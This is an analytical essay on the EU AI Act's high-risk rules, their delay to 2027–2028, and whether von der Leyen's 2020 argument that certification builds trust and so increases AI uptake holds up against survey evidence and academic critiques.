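The list of uses covers some of what the sector test missed. It includes CV-sorting software and credit scoring, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains, but not a private landlord's choice of tenants, so it is incomplete too. The exemption for harmless systems, which the Parliament and the Council added, brings back something like the White Paper's second criterion. Companies decide for themselves whether their systems qualify and must document their reasons, so the old concern that firms would play down their risks still applies.

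The Parliament and the Council also added the chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, according to the European Parliament's overview *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The White Paper's test would have been hard to apply to these models because it depended on an AI system's sector and intended use, and a general-purpose model isn't limited to one of either.

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but as of December 2026 they still do not. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that this was a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy and that consumers would bear the consequences. He warned that somebody might lose a loan because of a biased model. The Parliament approved the delay on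 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council followed on 29 June.

The official reason was mainly practical. Companies that follow the EU's technical standards for AI can presume they comply with the law, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard and were still preparing the rest. The amendments also narrowed the rules a little. AI in a product is no longer automatically high-risk if it only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

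Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, since 2 December 2026. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates for high-risk AI as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The supermarket's recruitment filter falls under the first date. A diagnostic tool that counts as a medical device would normally fall under the second, eight and a half years after the White Paper.

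## What did von der Leyen say about trust in AI, and does her argument hold?

In early 2020 von der Leyen argued that rules for high-risk AI would make the technology trustworthy, and that people would then use it more. I think she was about half right. Testing AI before sale can give people a good reason to trust it, but the evidence that trust determines whether they use it is fairly weak, and many people affected by high-risk AI never choose to use it.

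She made the argument in a speech, in remarks to the press and in a newspaper article. In *Keynote speech by President von der Leyen at the World Economic Forum*, given in Davos on 22 January, von der Leyen (2020) repeated the comparison with the GDPR that she had made to the Parliament in November, saying that Europe had to set "a similar frame" for AI. It would protect privacy, autonomy and safety, leave room for research, and let digital businesses grow in Europe "provided that they comply with it". The Commission's proposal four weeks later was only loosely similar. The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, while the proposed binding rules covered only high-risk AI.

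On 19 February 2020, the day the White Paper came out, von der Leyen told journalists in Brussels that she wanted the new technologies "to deserve the trust of our citizens" (*Press remarks by President von der Leyen on the Commission's new strategy*, 2020).

The article appeared that week in newspapers across Europe, including Handelsblatt, El Mundo and the Irish Examiner. In the version on the Hungarian site Portfolio, *European Commission President talks about shaping Europe's digital future*, von der Leyen (2020) called herself "a tech optimist" and traced this to her time as a medical student. But she conceded that technology, "and especially those who own it", had not yet earned many people's trust. She blamed disinformation and online platforms that misused their customers' data.

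In the same article she wrote that the aim was "not more regulation, but practical safeguards, accountability" and the possibility of human intervention. This is hard to take literally, because binding requirements and a compulsory check before sale are regulation, and a few paragraphs earlier she had announced a "legislative framework" for sharing data. She probably meant that she did not want rules for their own sake, which readers of business papers such as Handelsblatt would have welcomed.

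Von der Leyen summed up her programme as "tech sovereignty", which she defined as Europe's capability to "make its own choices, based on its own values, respecting its own rules". She had used a similar phrase in the political guidelines about mastering critical technologies. The new definition also covered rule-making, so an AI law became part of Europe's independence and less of a constraint on its industry.

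### The argument in steps

Von der Leyen never set out her argument formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People use technology that they trust.
2. Technology should have to deserve that trust.
3. Products that pass tests and get a certificate before sale deserve it.
4. Rules that demand this of high-risk AI therefore protect people's rights and also help the economy, because more people will use AI.

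The second step is the soundest. She wrote that she understood why some people were sceptics, when she could have treated distrust as ignorance and promised a publicity campaign. People can also trust AI too much, in which case more trust would not help them. In a global study from 2025, 66% of people said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

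### Do people need to trust AI to use it?

The White Paper states the first step of her argument more strongly than von der Leyen did. It calls trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of AI, and lack of trust "a main factor" holding uptake back, along with a lack of investment and skills. It gives no source for this.

A survey that the Commission had ordered was still under way at the time. Kazakova, Dunne and colleagues (2020), in *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence*, reported on telephone interviews with 9,640 firms in 30 countries between January and March 2020. The interviewers asked each firm which obstacles to using AI applied to it, and whether they were major or minor. Among EU firms that said an obstacle applied to them, 57% called the difficulty of hiring skilled staff a major obstacle, 52% said the same of cost, and only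 28% said so of citizens' lack of trust. About a third of firms said that lack of trust did not apply to them as an obstacle, so the 28% is roughly 18% of all firms asked.

But trust mattered more for some firms and technologies than for others. Public distrust was a major obstacle for 34% of the firms that planned to adopt AI within two years. The researchers also compared firms already using a technology with firms planning to use it. If an obstacle worried the second group more, they assumed it had probably stopped other firms from adopting the technology. On this measure, public distrust had held back recommendation engines (programs that suggest products or films) and autonomous machines, but the researchers found no clear effect on forecasting software. That makes sense, because customers deal with a recommendation engine directly and rarely know how a warehouse predicts its orders.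 The researchers admitted that the method is rough, since firms may also worry less once they have learned to use a technology.

The firms' own doubts about AI were more common than their worries about the public. Among firms to which each obstacle applied, 40% called it a major problem that complex algorithms were "difficult to understand and trust", and 33% called liability for damage a major problem. A law that required suppliers to document their systems and made clear who pays when something goes wrong could ease these doubts, even if the public never heard of it. This is a better economic case for AI rules than von der Leyen's. The Commission also made this case in the White Paper, when it wrote that companies needed legal certainty.

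More recent survey evidence counts against the first step of her argument, that people must trust AI before they will use it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed people in 47 countries. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least a fifth must therefore have been using AI regularly without being willing to trust it. So trust is not a prerequisite for use, at least for the everyday tools that most people have in mind when they answer such questions. But 70% thought that AI needed regulation, so there was public support for von der Leyen's rules even if her economic reason for them was doubtful.

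Her supporters could reply that people are more careful when more is at stake. Some evidence supports this. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, describe an experiment in which Americans trusted an algorithmic judge less than a human one and were less willing to take a case to it, although they accepted that it might be quicker and cheaper.

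However, people can seldom refuse high-risk AI. Employers choose the programs that sort CVs, and public authorities choose the ones that check benefit claims. They may be content with systems that applicants and claimants distrust. That distrust is still a good reason for rules, since applicants and claimants can't protect themselves by going elsewhere. But this is an argument about fairness, which would hold even if the rules did nothing for growth.

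The fourth step also assumes that people will notice when AI becomes more trustworthy. Laux and colleagues mention a case where openness seems to have reduced trust. The British government began giving Parliament detailed annual reports on the use of animals in laboratories, hoping to increase trust, but the public apparently became more suspicious of scientists and drug companies.

### Cars, chemicals, cosmetics and toys

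Von der Leyen told the press that certifying AI was "a very simple question", because the EU did it "just the same way" with cars, chemicals, cosmetics and toys. The comparison has some merit. Few drivers can judge a new car's brakes, but they buy the car anyway because somebody competent has checked them.

But the EU treats these four products differently. A national authority has to approve a new type of car before anyone can sell it. Toy makers can usually check their own products against European standards. A cosmetics company needs a safety assessment by a qualified person but no official approval, and chemical companies register most substances by submitting safety data. "Tested and certified" is therefore accurate for cars but too strong for the other three. The AI Act relies heavily on self-assessment, so it ended up closer to the rules for toys.

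Even approval by an authority can fail. Volkswagen sold millions of approved diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them.

A more basic difficulty is that a crash test measures something physical, and the result holds wherever the car is driven. Harm to people's rights depends much more on who uses a system and for what, as the Commission acknowledged in the White Paper when it called such risks "context dependent". An inspector can measure how often a recruitment program rejects women, but testing cannot settle whether the employer should use it to rank people at all.

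AI systems can also change after sale, as the Commission admitted. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of a certified program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients than the developers had planned for. The supplier retrains the program overnight, repeatedly for about a month, and adds constraints to make it fairer to older patients. The hospital's engineers also make changes. The program's accuracy stays the same, and the supplier insists it is still the same system. Many of the doctors think it is a new one and want a full reassessment, which would be expensive.

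The AI Act requires monitoring of systems in use and a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Ferrario argues that a system stays the same only if its function, the standards promised for it and how well it meets them all stay the same. By that test, the hospital probably has a new system, unless the supplier had set out the changes in advance.

I don't think this defeats von der Leyen's comparison. Cars need regular inspections too, and a certificate can lapse when a product changes. But she spoke only of testing AI before it entered the market, and a system that its supplier retrains every night needs most of its testing afterwards.

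### Where her remarks went beyond the White Paper

Von der Leyen was presenting a consultation paper, but a listener could easily have thought that the Commission had already decided what to do.

| Subject | Von der Leyen's press remarks | White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as high-risk | AI that "potentially interferes with people's rights" | A risky sector and a risky use, with some exceptions |
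| Checks before sale | AI has to be "tested and certified" | An assessment that "could include" testing, inspection or certification |
| Training data | "free of any bias" | "sufficiently representative" |
| Human control | A person "must always be in control of critical decisions" | Depends on the use, and a human might review some decisions only afterwards |
| Police | Among the fields needing particular care | Not among the example sectors |

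In every row, von der Leyen promised people at least as much protection as the Commission had proposed, and usually more. That pattern is awkward in a speech about deserving trust, even though most of the individual differences could come from simplifying for a press conference.

The gap is widest on data. Von der Leyen's example was a medical program trained mainly on data from men, which would "not be fit for purpose" for women. For instance, a program trained to detect heart attacks from men's records may miss one in a woman whose symptoms differ. Representative data would help a great deal in this case, which the Commission also used as an example in the White Paper.

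They would not make the program free of all bias, and they might help little in other fields. Suppose a company trains a recruitment program on a complete record of its past decisions. The data represent those decisions perfectly, so if its managers turned down good female candidates for 20 years, the program will learn to do the same. "Sufficiently representative" is a better standard because a developer can meet it, although somebody still has to decide what is sufficient. The AI Act kept the phrase.

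Shortly before she gave this example, von der Leyen said that "technology is always neutral, it depends on what we make with it". Her example refutes this, because the medical program would fail women even if every doctor who used it had the best intentions. The fault is in the product. The White Paper says that risks can come from a system's design as well as its data, and cites research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made few errors with lighter-skinned men and many with darker-skinned women.

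Her claim is true if "what we make with it" includes design, but then it only means that people are responsible for the technology they build. If she had believed that all the danger lay in use, she would have had little reason to make developers test their products before sale.

### Is "trustworthy" the same as "acceptably risky"?

Laux and colleagues, of the Oxford Internet Institute, object to the third step. They argue that in the draft AI Act of 2021 the Commission treated AI as trustworthy once experts, often the developer's own, judged its risks acceptable. They note that the White Paper did not yet include the idea of acceptable risk. Their criticism therefore applies only indirectly to what von der Leyen said in 2020, though she too inferred that AI deserved trust if it passed a test.

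Laux and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness from the acceptability of risk. Whether a risk is acceptable is partly a value judgement, and the people who bear the risk may not share the experts' values. In the Netherlands, authorities used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods and stopped after widespread criticism. People who live there could reasonably distrust the next such system even if it were certified. Laux and colleagues think institutions have to maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks, explanation and accountability, so a label awarded before sale cannot establish it. They also reviewed 33 empirical papers on trust in public-sector AI and found none with participants from the EU, so the Commission had little evidence for its prediction of how Europeans would react.

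Ho and Caals (2024) give the best reply in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*. Nobody has the time or knowledge to investigate every system they depend on, so people need stand-ins for trustworthiness, and legal requirements can supply them. The law divides the work of checking among developers, users and authorities, much as a hospital divides it among doctors, nurses and pharmacists so that a patient who trusts the hospital does not have to check each of them. On this view, certification gives people who cannot examine the risk themselves a sensible reason to trust, so it does not confuse trust with risk.

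Laux and colleagues concede part of this, calling the Commission's strategy "not unfounded" and accepting that audits backed by sanctions can enforce trustworthiness. I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, but it depends on who does the checking. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) similarly argues that judgements about acceptable risk will not promote trustworthiness unless those who make them have legitimacy. An outside assessor whom the developer chooses and pays has a motive to be lenient. When the developer assesses its own system, the public has to take the developer's word for it, which a certificate is supposed to make unnecessary.
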